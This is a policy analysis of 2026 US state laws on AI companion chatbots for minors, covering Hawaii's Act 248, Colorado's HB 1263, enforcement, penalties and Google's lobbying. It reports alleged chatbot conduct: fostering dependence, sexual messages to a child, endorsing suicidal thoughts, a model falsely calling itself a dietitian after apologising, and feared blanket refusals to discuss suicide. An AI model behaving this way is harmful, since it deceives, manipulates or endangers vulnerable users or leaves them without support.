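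The attorney general's department recommended deleting the clause because it regulated speech according to its content and was vague. Courts presume content-based laws unconstitutional under the First Amendment, and usually uphold them only if the state has a compelling reason and restricts no more speech than necessary. The bill did not define phrases such as "simulate emotional dependence", so companies could not be sure what it prohibited and officials might enforce it arbitrarily.

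The vagueness objection is convincing because "I'm always here for you" could be simulated dependence or ordinary politeness, and the original bill gave operators no way to tell which. The objection about content is harder to assess, because courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. Both objections would also apply to the Arizona, Nebraska and Idaho bills, which used similar examples.

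The Senate committees noted the concern about speech and replaced the clause with the narrower rule that the department had proposed, against posing as a human during a crisis. In its letter of 4 March, in the packet headed by the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General, Google nevertheless praised the bill for limiting romantic and sentient personas, and did not ask the committee to restore the clause. It repeated the praise in its letter of 24 March, in the packet headed by the Hawaii State Department of Education (2026), although the House had not yet restored any such limits. Google most likely reused its standard text without checking it against the new draft.

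Tobin noticed the gap and gave the House committees hypothetical examples of what a chatbot could still tell a child. In his testimony, which is in both Department of Education packets, he urged legislators to adopt the limits in HB 1782.

The House did so at the end of March, when its consumer protection committee expanded the list of outputs that operators had to take reasonable measures to prevent, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1484-26* (2026). In the House's last version of *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the list included suggestions that a chatbot could have a romantic relationship with a minor and techniques "designed to foster prolonged interaction or emotional dependency", such as simulated exclusivity. Polite or encouraging remarks remained acceptable. The table applies that version and Act 248 to six of Tobin's examples.

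| Example | House version | Act 248 |
|---|---|---|
| "I feel things deeply, just like you do." | Restricted unless a disclosure accompanies it | Probably allowed |
| "No one will ever understand you the way I do." | Probably restricted | Probably allowed |
| "I wish I could hold your hand right now." | Restricted | Probably allowed |
| "You're the only person I talk to like this, my love" | Restricted | Probably allowed |
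| A surprise that the child can see only "if you keep talking to me" | Restricted | Prohibited |
| "Here's a special gift just for you" | Probably restricted | Prohibited only if it counts as an unpredictable reward |

The attorney general's department did not repeat its constitutional objection when it commented on the House's limits in April. It asked for definitions of terms such as "emotional dependency" and recommended deleting a redundant clause, and the House Judiciary Committee did both. The department did not explain why it had no objection this time, but one likely reason is that the House text focused more on deception and manipulative design than on particular statements. Another is that the department had already proposed changes to this wording in HB 1782, according to Tobin. The limits might still have failed in court.

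The conference committee deleted the new limits in the House version without giving a reason. NetChoice had asked the House in March to remove what it called "behavioral design prohibitions", and TechNet had objected to rules on product design. Google had supported the House version, but it may not have wanted to keep the limits, since it had also supported earlier drafts while asking for changes.

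Act 248 replaces the House's limits with one rule, that an operator must not allow a companion to "generate outputs to discourage disengagement" by a known minor. This is stricter in one respect, because taking reasonable measures is not enough to comply. But the rule covers only attempts to keep the child from leaving, so a chatbot can still tell a child that nobody else understands her, as long as it doesn't discourage her from logging off.

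Operators may still offer minors a simulated romance if they avoid the sexual content that the act restricts. This is strange because the act applies only to products designed to simulate a human-like relationship, and its findings list simulated companionship and emotional dependency among the dangers to minors.

Washington's HB 2225 deals with the problem in more detail. The version Tobin quoted, which had passed both chambers, listed excessive praise, mimicking a romantic partnership, prompting a user to return for emotional support, and expressing loneliness or guilt when a user wants to end a conversation. These specific examples resolve much of the vagueness objection, but not the concern about regulating speech by its content.

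### Rewards, parental tools and advertising

Act 248 forbids operators from giving known minors "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" if the intent is to increase engagement. Slot machines keep people playing in the same way, because the next reward could come at any time. The clause is much narrower than the ban on "gamification" that Google described. An operator can still reward a child for logging in every day, because that reward is predictable. The state must also prove the operator's intent. Affectionate messages probably don't count as rewards similar to points.

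Google argued in its February letter that services should offer parents "a range of privacy-preserving settings" to suit different families. Unless Google struck out some of the words, its replacement clause only adds a comma to the original, so it is not clear what Google wanted to change. The original clause guaranteed tools to parents of children under 16. The Senate removed that guarantee and required tools for the parents of any minor only "as appropriate based on relevant risks", which left parents of younger children worse off.

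The final act goes further, requiring tools for managing screen time and account settings for all known minors and their parents, whatever the risk. The conference report describes these tools as available "automatically", but that word is not in the act, so an operator could probably leave them off until a parent finds them. HB 1782 would also have given parents high-level information about how their child used the chatbot.

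Google's March definition of "targeted advertising" would have narrowed the Senate's ban on using minors' data so that it covered only ads based on activity "across nonaffiliated websites or online applications". With that definition, the bill would not have stopped Google from using a child's conversations with Gemini to choose the ads she saw on YouTube, because Google owns both services.

The second Senate draft of *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did not include Google's definition, and it extended the ban to adults, as the consumer protection office had requested. NetChoice objected that targeted advertising pays for many free services, and that nobody had established that it caused the harms the bill addressed. TechNet argued that such rules belonged in a general privacy law.

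A House committee then removed the bill's requirements on personal data, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1269-26*. The committee had marked both groups' letters as late, so members might not consider them. The removal suited Google better than the definition it had proposed in March. The bill also lost its ban on profiling users for "engagement optimization", which was closer to the families' complaints than advertising was.

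### Annual reports

From 2028, operators must report each year to the Hawaii health department's behavioral health administration. They must state how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year and describe their protocols on suicide and self-harm. NetChoice warned that public disclosure of safety systems would give bad actors "a roadmap" for evading them, but the act doesn't require operators to publish the reports.

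The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. A rise could mean that more users are in distress, that the operator has become better at noticing them, or that its system reacts to harmless remarks. The act does not require operators to report how many users they have. At the 0.15 percent rate in the OpenAI figures that Jai Jaisimha cited, a service with 100,000 users would have about 150 who showed signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Twenty referrals would suggest that the operator was missing most of them, but the department could not judge this without knowing the number of users.

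### Research on whether the safeguards work

The Imua Alliance gave the most detailed summary of research in the March hearings. It described a nationally representative 2025 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which found that about one in eight people aged 12 to 21 used chatbots for mental health advice. Of these, 66 percent did so at least monthly, and more than 93 percent said the advice felt helpful. These findings establish a need for good crisis responses, but they don't establish that the advice was sound, since users could also give high ratings to a chatbot that always agrees with them.

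A 2025 Common Sense Media survey of teenagers aged 13 to 17 found that 72 percent had used AI companions and 52 percent used them regularly, according to the same testimony. A third had used them for social interaction or relationships. The alliance also cited a 2025 study which found that generative AI's answers to questions about suicide varied considerably in quality and safety. The alliance did not report the study's sample size or scores.

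The State Council on Mental Health similarly told the House that some research had found limited benefits from mental health chatbots, particularly for mild to moderate distress, but that they performed unevenly in a crisis. This supports requiring operators to test their crisis responses, which Act 248 does not expressly do.

Neither witness cited research that tested the law's remedies. Researchers could test break reminders by showing them to some users but not others and comparing how long each group keeps chatting. For crisis referrals, the important measure is how many people contact the service. A hotline number that a user can close, as CBS News journalists could on Character.AI, may satisfy the law without leading to a call.

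Hawaii's Office of Wellness and Resilience pointed out that the American Psychological Association supports AI disclosures, crisis protocols and parental oversight. Expert endorsement is useful when there are few trials, but it does not show how well these measures work.

Aloha Independent Living Hawaii, a disability organisation, supported the bill's aims but worried that safety protocols could block mental health support for disabled people who rely on chatbots. An operator afraid of penalties might program its chatbot to refuse to discuss suicide at all and give users who want to talk only a phone number.

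### Juliana Peralta's conversations under Act 248

If Act 248 had applied to Character.AI in 2023, and the company had known that Juliana was 13, the crisis protocol would have made the clearest difference. When she told Hero, 55 times, that she felt suicidal, the company would have had to make reasonable efforts to refer her to a crisis line. But the act would not have required it to alert her parents, end the conversation or have a person step in, as her mother wanted.

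The prevention protocol that Google asked Hawaii to delete would probably have mattered less in her case. Hero's published replies did not encourage suicide, so the main failure was in how it responded to what she wrote.

Only some of the sexually explicit messages that her parents alleged would have violated the act. It would have restricted messages that told her to engage in sexual conduct or commented sexually on her body, but not necessarily a written scene between characters. Her objections would not have changed how the act treated such a scene, but they would have made it harder for the company to claim that its safeguards were reasonable.

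The House's limits on emotional dependency and simulated exclusivity directly addressed her parents' allegation that the company designed its chatbots to make children dependent, but Act 248 does not directly address it. It is less clear whether the act covers the complaint's claim that Hero pressed her to keep coming back. A plea not to leave would discourage disengagement, but an invitation to return tomorrow might not. Washington's clause on prompting users to return for emotional support fits this claim better.

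Parental tools would have helped only if Juliana's mother had known about the account, but she thought Juliana was texting friends. The annual report would not have revealed the problem either, because it gives only the company's total number of referrals. If the app had referred Juliana to a crisis line all 55 times, the health department could not have known that those 55 referrals concerned one child.

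## Who can enforce the laws and who is liable

If Character.AI had broken Act 248 in its conversations with Juliana Peralta, her parents could not have sued the company under the act. They could have complained to Hawaii's attorney general or its consumer protection office, which would have decided whether to bring a case. Under California's SB 243, they could have sued the company themselves. Google's main request on enforcement in Hawaii concerned this right to sue.

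### Enforcement by the state or by families

An attorney general is a state's chief lawyer. In a typical case under a chatbot law, the attorney general asks a court to order the company to stop breaking the law and to pay a civil penalty, which normally goes to the state. A bereaved family can supply evidence, but the attorney general decides whether to sue and when to settle.

As introduced, Nebraska's LB 1185 allowed the attorney general to sue on behalf of "any person aggrieved" by a violation and recover actual damages, so parents might receive compensation without hiring a lawyer. If the attorney general declined the case, the bill gave parents no other remedy.

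A chatbot law can also declare that a violation counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under the state's general law against such business practices, so that officials can use the investigative powers and penalties they already have. In the packet headed by the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs, the state's consumer protection office requested such a clause, which would have given the office "clear legal authority" to act alongside the attorney general. But many of these general laws also let consumers sue, so the clause can allow private lawsuits even if it never mentions them.

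A private right of action lets a family choose its own lawyer, demand the company's internal documents and keep any damages. The family must still prove that the company broke the law and that the violation caused the harm, which is difficult to show after a suicide because there is rarely a single cause. The statute makes the violation easier to prove because it sets out a chatbot company's duties to children, which a court would otherwise have to work out.

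### Google's objection in Hawaii

Google had asked Hawaii to delete the unfair-practice clause because it believed the clause created a private right of action. The clause did not mention private suits, but section 480-13 of Hawaii's statutes lets a consumer injured by an unfair or deceptive practice sue for $1,000 or three times the damages, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

This probably wouldn't have helped many bereaved families, because Hawaii's law defines a consumer as someone who buys something, tries to, or is invited to, and teenagers often use chatbots for free.

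Deleting the clause might not have worked for Google either. The bill added its rules to chapter 481B, and section 481B-4 already treats violations of that chapter as unfair or deceptive practices, so the bill had to rule out private suits expressly if it was to rule them out at all. The packet headed by the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General shows that the department cited section 481B-4 in March when it proposed more consistent wording.

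In the Hawaii State Legislature's final text of Act 248, the clause uses the department's wording but adds that nothing in the section creates a private right of action to enforce it or supports one "under any other law". The consumer protection office kept its authority to act. Google did not get the deletion it had requested, but the added language removed its only stated reason for the request. The addition also brought Hawaii's law closer to Nebraska's bill, which had ruled out a private right of action from the start.

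### Penalties for 1,000 violations

Nebraska's bill set civil penalties of at least $1,000 per violation and at most $500,000 per operator. It became law as part of LB 525, according to the Nebraska Legislature. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, gives the same $1,000 minimum for the enacted chatbot rules. The comparison below assumes that the cap also stayed the same.

An operator reaches that cap after 500 violations at the minimum rate, and further violations add nothing to the penalty. The cap does not apply to actual damages, so a case over several deaths could cost a company much more. But where damages are hard to prove, $500,000 does little to deter a large company. Act 248's findings mention a New Mexico jury that in March 2026 ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties under that state's consumer protection law, 750 times Nebraska's cap.

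Colorado's proposed penalty rose as its bill advanced. The original bill set it at $1,000 per violation. An amended summary reproduced by the bill-tracking site Bill Sponsor listed $5,000 and counted each unlawful output as a separate violation. The governor signed the bill on 29 May. *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026), from the advocacy group Healthier Colorado, put the penalty at $20,000 per violation, with no cap.

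The higher figure is probably right for the enacted law. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff still gave a maximum of $5,000 on 4 May, but the Senate amended the bill after that. *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, an article by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives a maximum of $20,000 for a different AI law enforced through the same Colorado Consumer Protection Act. The Senate may have removed the bill's own figure, so that the Act's general maximum applied.

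Act 248 sets no amount of its own. Hawaii's general law on unfair practices provides for $500 to $10,000 per violation.

California's SB 243, as passed in 2025, lets an injured person claim the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Oregon's SB 1546 also provides for $1,000 per violation. Washington's HB 2225 relies on the state's consumer protection act, which allows private suits only over injury to a person's "business or property". Washington courts have not treated personal injury as meeting that test, so the right to sue may be of little use to parents whose child has died.

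| Law | Who receives the money | Amount per violation | 1,000 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | State | At least $1,000, up to $500,000 per operator | $500,000 |
| Colorado | State | Up to $20,000 | Up to $20 million |
| Hawaii | State | $500 to $10,000 | $500,000 to $10 million |
| California and Oregon | Injured people who sue | At least $1,000 | At least $1 million |
| Washington | Injured people who sue | Proven loss to business or property | Depends on the losses |

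The totals depend heavily on how a court counts violations. If each inadequate reply to Juliana's 55 messages about feeling suicidal were a violation, the minimum would be $55,000 in Nebraska or California, and the maximum in Colorado would be $1.1 million. But a company could argue that the law only requires it to adopt a crisis protocol, and that having none is a single violation however many children it affects. Nebraska's minimum would then fall to $1,000, although a court could award more. Colorado's amended bill partly addressed this by counting outputs, but a missing protocol is not an output.

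### The dispute over private suits

Google did not explain in its letter what was wrong with private suits. The usual business objection is that they are costly and unpredictable. Suppose a software fault removes a chatbot's AI disclaimer for one day, and 100,000 minors use it during that time. At $1,000 per minor, the company could face claims of $100 million even if hardly anyone was harmed, and it might settle a weak case to avoid that risk. Juries might also disagree about what "reasonable measures" means, while an attorney general can apply one interpretation across the state and give a company time to correct an honest mistake.

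This argument is weaker against California's law, which lets people sue only if they have suffered an injury, so most of the 100,000 minors would have no claim. A legislature could also cap the fixed damages, or waive them when a company quickly corrects a fault, and still let the parents of a dead child sue.

Critics of relying on attorneys general answer that the state will not have enough staff, and Hawaii's own agencies gave them evidence. In March the consumer protection office asked for $450,000 for a technologist, an attorney and an investigator. The technologist would assess technical evidence and help draft subpoenas, the legal orders that make a company hand over information. The attorney general's department also wrote that enforcement by the two agencies "will require additional resources". Act 248 contains no money for either, so the legislature ruled out private suits without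 funding the public enforcement meant to replace them. The $450,000 would also have used up most of the largest penalty that Nebraska's bill allowed.

Colorado did not add staff either. The legislature's analysts, the Colorado Legislative Council Staff, expected the Department of Law to rank chatbot complaints alongside its other consumer cases and investigate them as resources allowed. They forecast few new court cases because they assumed that operators would obey the law. In July, after the bill had become law, they still expected only a minimal workload.

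But attorneys general can share the work. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They filed separately but used the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about the safety of its products, particularly to parents.

Arizona, Idaho and Nebraska were among the eight, and legislators in all three had considered the shared text that Google supported. Arizona's governor had vetoed its chatbot bill, and Nebraska's rules do not apply until July 2027. Their attorneys general therefore did not need a new chatbot law to challenge a company over its safety claims. A chatbot law makes it easier to bring a different kind of case, against a company that made no promises but failed to take a required precaution.

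The October suits weaken the staffing objection in cases against the largest companies, but less so in cases against small operators or over a single death that gets little publicity. An attorney general may also have no reason to act for a family from outside the state. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon whose father joined the litigation against OpenAI in California and could hardly have relied on Nebraska's attorney general to act for him.

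### The developer exemption

Act 248's developer exemption protects the maker of an AI model when a system "developed by a third party" breaks the rules. If a start-up built a companion app on a Google model, the start-up, not Google, would be liable for violations. The exemption would not protect Google if Gemini broke the rules, because no third party is involved.

This division makes sense because the start-up decides which characters to offer, knows more about its customers and can see their conversations. If a model developer were liable for every customer's product, it might supply only large firms it trusted.

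In March Google proposed rewording the exemption to refer to a conversational AI system "made available to the public". If those words were meant to replace "developed", the exemption would have depended on who offered the chatbot instead of who built it. A model company could have built almost an entire chatbot, let another business put it online and still claimed the exemption. The law might not have covered that business either, since the final act counts a company as an operator only if it both develops a companion and makes it available. Legislators kept "developed" in the final text.

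Nebraska's original exemption had a different flaw. It covered a system that a third party developed to provide a chatbot service "for such developer". Read literally, this protects a model company when a contractor builds a chatbot on its behalf, but not when the company sells access to an independent business, which is more common. The wording was probably a drafting mistake, and the committee later changed it.

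Aidgentic, the small firm that opposed SB 3001, thought the whole division was unfair. Its chief operating officer, Coltrane Kubo, compared it to holding a website builder liable for a fault in the browser. He thought the bill would have made small Hawaiian firms solve problems that the largest AI companies had not, and might have driven the small firms out of the state.

Such a firm cannot retrain the model, as Kubo said, but it can choose a different model, filter messages, limit the subjects its chatbot discusses and show a crisis number when a user mentions suicide. Most of the duties concerning a chatbot's output also required reasonable measures, and a court would presumably expect less from a small firm than from Google. The objection is most persuasive when a firm has done all this and a hidden fault in the model still causes harm, because the exemption then protects the only company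 able to fix the fault.

A legislature could have made each company responsible for what it controls. The operator would be responsible for age checks, crisis referrals and the design of its characters, and the model developer for faults that it knew about but did not disclose or repair. Neither Google nor Aidgentic proposed this. Hawaii later switched to regulating AI companions, which probably put most of the business tools that Aidgentic builds outside the law, but the problem remains for small companies that offer companion apps.

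The exemption protects a model developer only from liability under "this section," not from lawsuits based on other law.

### Negligence and product-liability suits

Families sued chatbot companies before any of these statutes existed, mostly for negligence or under product-liability law. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A product-liability case is mainly about whether the product was defective, and some claims do not require proof of carelessness.

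Act 248 leaves both kinds of suit available because its duties and remedies are "cumulative" to those under other law and do not relieve an operator of its other legal duties. A company could present its compliance with the act to a jury as evidence that it was careful, but it would struggle to argue that compliance was a complete defence.

The bar on private suits makes the act less useful to a family in such a case. Courts often accept the violation of a safety law as evidence of negligence. In Hawaii, a company could object that the proviso forbids using the act this way to "support" a private right of action under other law. The family could answer that negligence suits existed long before the act and need no support from it. Nebraska's bill said only that it created no private right of action, so a family there would have a better chance of using a violation as evidence.

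The May 2025 ruling in Megan Garcia's case suggests how these suits may develop. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) reports that Judge Anne Conway held that the Character.AI app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions" within it. She pointed to the alleged lack of age verification and reporting tools. Under that distinction, Juliana's parents could more easily have sued over missing safeguards than over the content of Hero's messages. Conway also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

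Google argued that it neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and providing it with services did not amount to aiding wrongdoing. No court will now decide that question in Garcia's case, because her side dismissed the lawsuit in October 2026, after the settlement, on terms that bar them from suing again on the same claims.

OpenAI has since become the main defendant. In February 2026 a California court coordinated 12 cases against it, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains that the San Francisco court will handle the cases together, though they came from several counties, including Los Angeles and San Diego,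 because they raise common questions. A ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could therefore affect all of them. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families, filed four more suits with its partners in October, including the one over Mathias Habib's death.

Other courts are considering similar claims. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal case over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In a Florida case over a mass shooting, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Judges may well disagree about what a chatbot company must foresee. Barring private suits under the new statutes does not remove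 this uncertainty for companies and may prolong it, because courts must keep applying general rules not written for chatbots.

According to Moen, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. On 1 December, KQED still treated OpenAI's responsibility as an open question.

Even a family that wins its lawsuit may not be paid. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October with more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney for its assets, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. That bid would cover less than half the debt. The attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C. opposed the sale of the company's user data, which includes children's private conversations, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. When an operator cannot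 pay, a family has more reason to sue the company that supplied the operator's model or funding, but the developer exemption usually prevents the family from basing that claim on the new chatbot laws.

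## What Colorado and other states enacted

Colorado, where Juliana Peralta lived, passed a stricter law than Nebraska, although the two states' bills began with much of the same text. Peralta's mother still asked the governor to veto it, objecting mainly to the words "technically feasible", which had replaced "reasonable" in the clause on sexual content.

### The House rewrites HB 1263

Democratic Representatives Sean Camacho and Javier Mabrey, Democratic Senator Iman Jodeh and Republican Senator John Carson sponsored HB 1263 and introduced it on 19 February 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly. The advocacy group Healthier Colorado (2026) later wrote that its policy team had played "a key role in shaping the legislation from the start", and that sponsors and advocates had also consulted families and industry. Its account doesn't explain why the first version had the same six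 exemptions as the Arizona and Nebraska bills, since an advocacy group, like a legislator, can start from a draft that is already circulating.

At the House committee hearing on 26 March, the Colorado General Assembly recorded nine witnesses for the bill, six against, six seeking amendments and one neutral. The opponents included Cynthia Montoya, the National Parents Union and Blue Rising, a group that had held a town hall on chatbots the previous autumn. The Department of Law and the state's bankers' and hospital associations asked for amendments. No technology company or technology trade association appears on the list. The committee adopted four amendments and approved the bill 10 to 3.

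The table compares the Colorado General Assembly's original text with its 20 April version, which includes changes made in committee and on the House floor.

| Clause | As introduced | House version |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content for minors | "Reasonable" measures to prevent it | "Technically feasible" measures to prevent it |
| Simulated emotional dependence | Reasonable measures | Reasonable measures, which must also address isolation from real-world support |
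| Messages about suicide | Reasonable efforts to refer the user to a crisis service | A referral, plus escalation for repeated or severe signs of crisis |
| Telling adults they are talking to AI | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | Always |
| Parental tools for ages 13 to 17 | Where the risks justify them | Always |
| Claims of professional status | Anything that implies it | Only knowing or reckless statements |
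| Makers of AI models | Exempt when another company is the operator | No exemption |

Most of these changes made the bill stricter, but the rule on professional status became weaker. A character called "Doctor" that offered therapy might well have broken the original rule by implying that it was qualified. Under the House version, the state would have to prove that the operator knowingly or recklessly used words stating that the character was qualified.

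The House also added dietitians to the professions that this rule covers. Lauren Pickens, a dietitian, wrote in a packet of testimony headed by the Colorado Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics (2026) that more than one well-known model had called itself "my dietitian colleague" while she was using it. When she objected, the model apologised but later did it again. An operator could argue that it didn't know about such a remark, at least until someone complained.

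The House added exemptions for chatbots that help with payments and customer service, and for certain services used in health care. These were probably responses to the bank and hospital associations, which had asked for amendments, though the witness list doesn't record what either requested. The House passed the bill on 21 April by 40 votes to 24.

### The Senate and the call for a veto

Opposition had grown by the Senate committee hearing on 5 May. The Colorado General Assembly lists ten witnesses against the bill and eight for it. Montoya opposed it again, joined by Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Social Media Victims Law Center. The Colorado Alliance of Boys & Girls Clubs, which had wanted amendments in March, now supported the bill. The Kempe Foundation still wanted amendments.

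Sierra Kindig, a nurse who had attended Blue Rising's town hall, was surprised when the group emailed her to oppose the bill, saying it would create a "false sense of safety". She answered in written testimony that she would stay cautious about AI if the bill passed, and that children would get protections "now, not a decade too late".

Another opponent, who testified alongside Montoya, made Blue Rising's argument at greater length in an online essay, *When "Child Safety" Protects Big Tech Instead*. The author called the bill "worse than doing nothing" and argued that legislators promise to strengthen a weak law later, then refuse to return to the subject because they have just passed a bill. California, however, passed SB 243 in 2025 and replaced some of that law's weakest clauses with SB 1119 a year later.

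The essay also predicts that courts will probably dismiss families' lawsuits because of laws like this one. The House version, however, contains no clause barring negligence or product-liability suits. As in Hawaii, complying with the law might help a company's defence, but that is a much smaller obstacle for a family than a bar on suing.

The committee approved the bill 5–0. On the Senate floor, Senator Kyle Mullica, whose district includes Montoya's home, proposed an amendment requiring chatbots to end any conversation with a minor if it became sexual. According to the Miami Herald's *Colorado Senate approves bill regulating AI chatbots* (2026), the amendment also covered sexual content that a chatbot produced without prompting, and the Senate adopted it.

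That detail matters for Juliana's case because her mother said Juliana never started the sexual exchanges. The official summary of the enacted law is narrower than the newspaper's account. It describes a protocol that makes a chatbot end the exchange if the user's own message concerns sexual conduct with a minor. If the statute has the same limit, a chatbot that raised the subject itself would not trigger the protocol, although the operator would still have to take technically feasible measures against the content.

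Mullica also voted for an amendment that would have addressed Montoya's concerns about "technically feasible", but it failed. It was probably L.025, the only amendment the Senate is recorded as rejecting on the floor. The Senate passed the bill on 11 May by 24 votes to 11, with members of both parties on each side.

The night before, Montoya had asked Governor Jared Polis to veto the bill. She said that if technology companies could not stop their products from exploiting children, "they need to keep them off the shelves". She thought the bill would write loopholes into law even with Mullica's amendment. Mullica replied that there was more work to do but that legislators should not "sit idly by".

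The House accepted the Senate's changes on 12 May and passed the final bill by 42 votes to 22. Polis signed it on 29 May, the date given by both the legislature's record and the Colorado Legislative Council Staff, though the Colorado Attorney General's rulemaking page lists 1 July.

### The dispute over "technically feasible"

The official summary of the enacted law applies the "technically feasible" standard to both sexual content and emotional dependence. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) describes the law as requiring technically feasible measures against sexual content and reasonable measures against emotional dependence, the same distinction the House version made. The department's description is probably more accurate because it cites the relevant subsections of the statute.

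Montoya argued that the phrase "technically feasible" would give companies too much power to decide whether they had to add a protection. Her fellow witness wrote in an essay that a senator asked a technology lobbyist who would set the standard. The lobbyist reportedly answered that companies would create an industry standard together, and that none existed yet. The official witness list for 5 May names nobody from a technology company, so it is unclear who gave that answer.

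Healthier Colorado rejected this reading. It argued that the phrase gives no deference to companies, and that all that matters is whether a system can do something, "without factoring in economic or operational considerations". In its view, operators must "exhaust every effort available" to protect children from sexual exploitation.

Suppose an operator's filter blocks 95 percent of sexually explicit messages to minors, and adding a second filter would raise that to 99 percent but double the cost of running the chatbot. Under the original word, "reasonable", the operator could argue that the second filter was not worth the money. Under Healthier Colorado's reading, the operator would have to install it. Montoya fears that the operator would claim the second filter did not work with its product. The state might struggle to prove otherwise because the operator would hold the test results.

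Healthier Colorado has the better argument about cost. The law requires "commercially reasonable" or generally accepted methods for estimating age, so legislators knew how to let companies consider cost when they wanted to. Elsewhere in its draft rules, the Colorado Department of Law also treats cost and feasibility as distinct, listing both "marginal cost and technical feasibility" as factors that decide whether a company must have a person review an automated decision. That rule implements a different statute, so it is only a hint about how the department will read the chatbot law.

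The House version requires "technically feasible measures", not all such measures, so Healthier Colorado overstates the duty when it claims that operators must do everything possible. An operator could argue that one good filter is enough. Taken literally, a duty to do everything possible would also have strange results, because an operator can always block every minor or make a chatbot refuse any question that mentions sex, including a teenager's question about contraception. A court would probably require more than the cheapest filter but less than a complete block.

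The attorney general enforces the law, and a court decides what it means if a company disputes a case. The department's draft would explain how it intends to judge operators' measures while leaving operators "flexibility" in how they comply. Although the law doesn't leave the decision to industry, the critics are right that industry practice could influence the standard. The attorney general may well compare an operator with its competitors, and if all of them use weak filters, it will be harder to prove that a stronger one is feasible.

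Colorado's law lets a company that has taken every feasible measure keep offering its chatbot to children, even if the measures often fail. Montoya wanted such a product withdrawn. Connecticut's new law comes closer to her position, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). It forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions.

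### Google's position in Colorado

The records of the two main hearings contain no statement from Google for or against HB 1263. The best evidence of its interest is the opponent's essay, which describes Republican senators joking with "Google lobbyists outside the chamber" after the Senate hearing. The author was angry about the bill and does not explain how they recognised the lobbyists. Even if the account is accurate, it shows only that Google was following the bill.

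Montoya went further and said that technology companies had "undoubtedly" made the law "behind the scenes". The newspaper's report includes no evidence for this. The original bill had the exemptions that Google favoured in other states, but the House deleted the one for model developers and required operators to find out or estimate users' ages. Those changes took the bill further from the version that Google supported in Nebraska. The Senate committee then moved it back a little by partly restoring the exemption for embedded features, an amendment that is attributed in the hearing record to Jodeh, not to any company.

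### Colorado's rules for chatbot companies

Colorado's attorney general is the first regulator in the United States to write rules for a chatbot safety law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, or FPF (2026). FPF told the attorney general in July that several important terms had no definition. One was "emotional dependence", which also appears in the laws of Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Washington. It could mean something like addiction, such as when a child finds it hard to log off, or more broadly the use of a chatbot in place of friends and family. How Colorado defines the term could influence how other states interpret it.

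FPF also wanted the rules to explain when signs of a crisis are "repeated or severe" enough for an operator to do more than provide a hotline number. Juliana's 55 messages to Hero would surely count as repeated, but a single vague remark is harder to classify, and FPF warned that software often misses indirect expressions of suicidal thoughts. Detecting such expressions requires an operator to analyse what users write about their health and relationships, so FPF asked for limits on how long operators could keep that information and what else they could use it for.

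The draft rules would also make Colorado's annual reports more useful than Hawaii's. According to Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), operators would have to report the outcomes of crisis referrals, the ages of their users, and how they estimate age. A regulator could then begin to judge whether referrals help users. The law firm warned that companies might have to build new systems to measure this before January.

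The department planned to circulate a revised draft by 23 September and hold a public hearing on 26 October. It intended the rules to take effect with the law on 1 January 2027.

### Outcomes in other states

Tobey and colleagues, who are lawyers, counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The table covers the states whose bills appear most often in the debate over Google's role, along with others that passed comparable laws.

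| State and bill | Status | Takes effect | Google's documented position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska, LB 525 | Signed in April 2026 | July 2027 | Supported the chatbot text as LB 1185 |
| Hawaii, SB 3001 | Signed on 14 July 2026 | On signing | Supported it and asked for amendments |
| Idaho, S 1297 | Enacted | 2027 | Supported it |
| Arizona, HB 2311 | Vetoed | Did not become law | Supported it |
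| Colorado, HB 1263 | Signed on 29 May 2026 | January 2027 | None found |
| Iowa, SF 2417 | Enacted | 2027 | None found |
| Georgia, SB 540 | Enacted | 2027 | None found |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Enacted | 2027 | None found |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Enacted | 2027 | None found |
| California, SB 1119 | Signed on 10 September 2026 | Main duties in July 2027 | None found |

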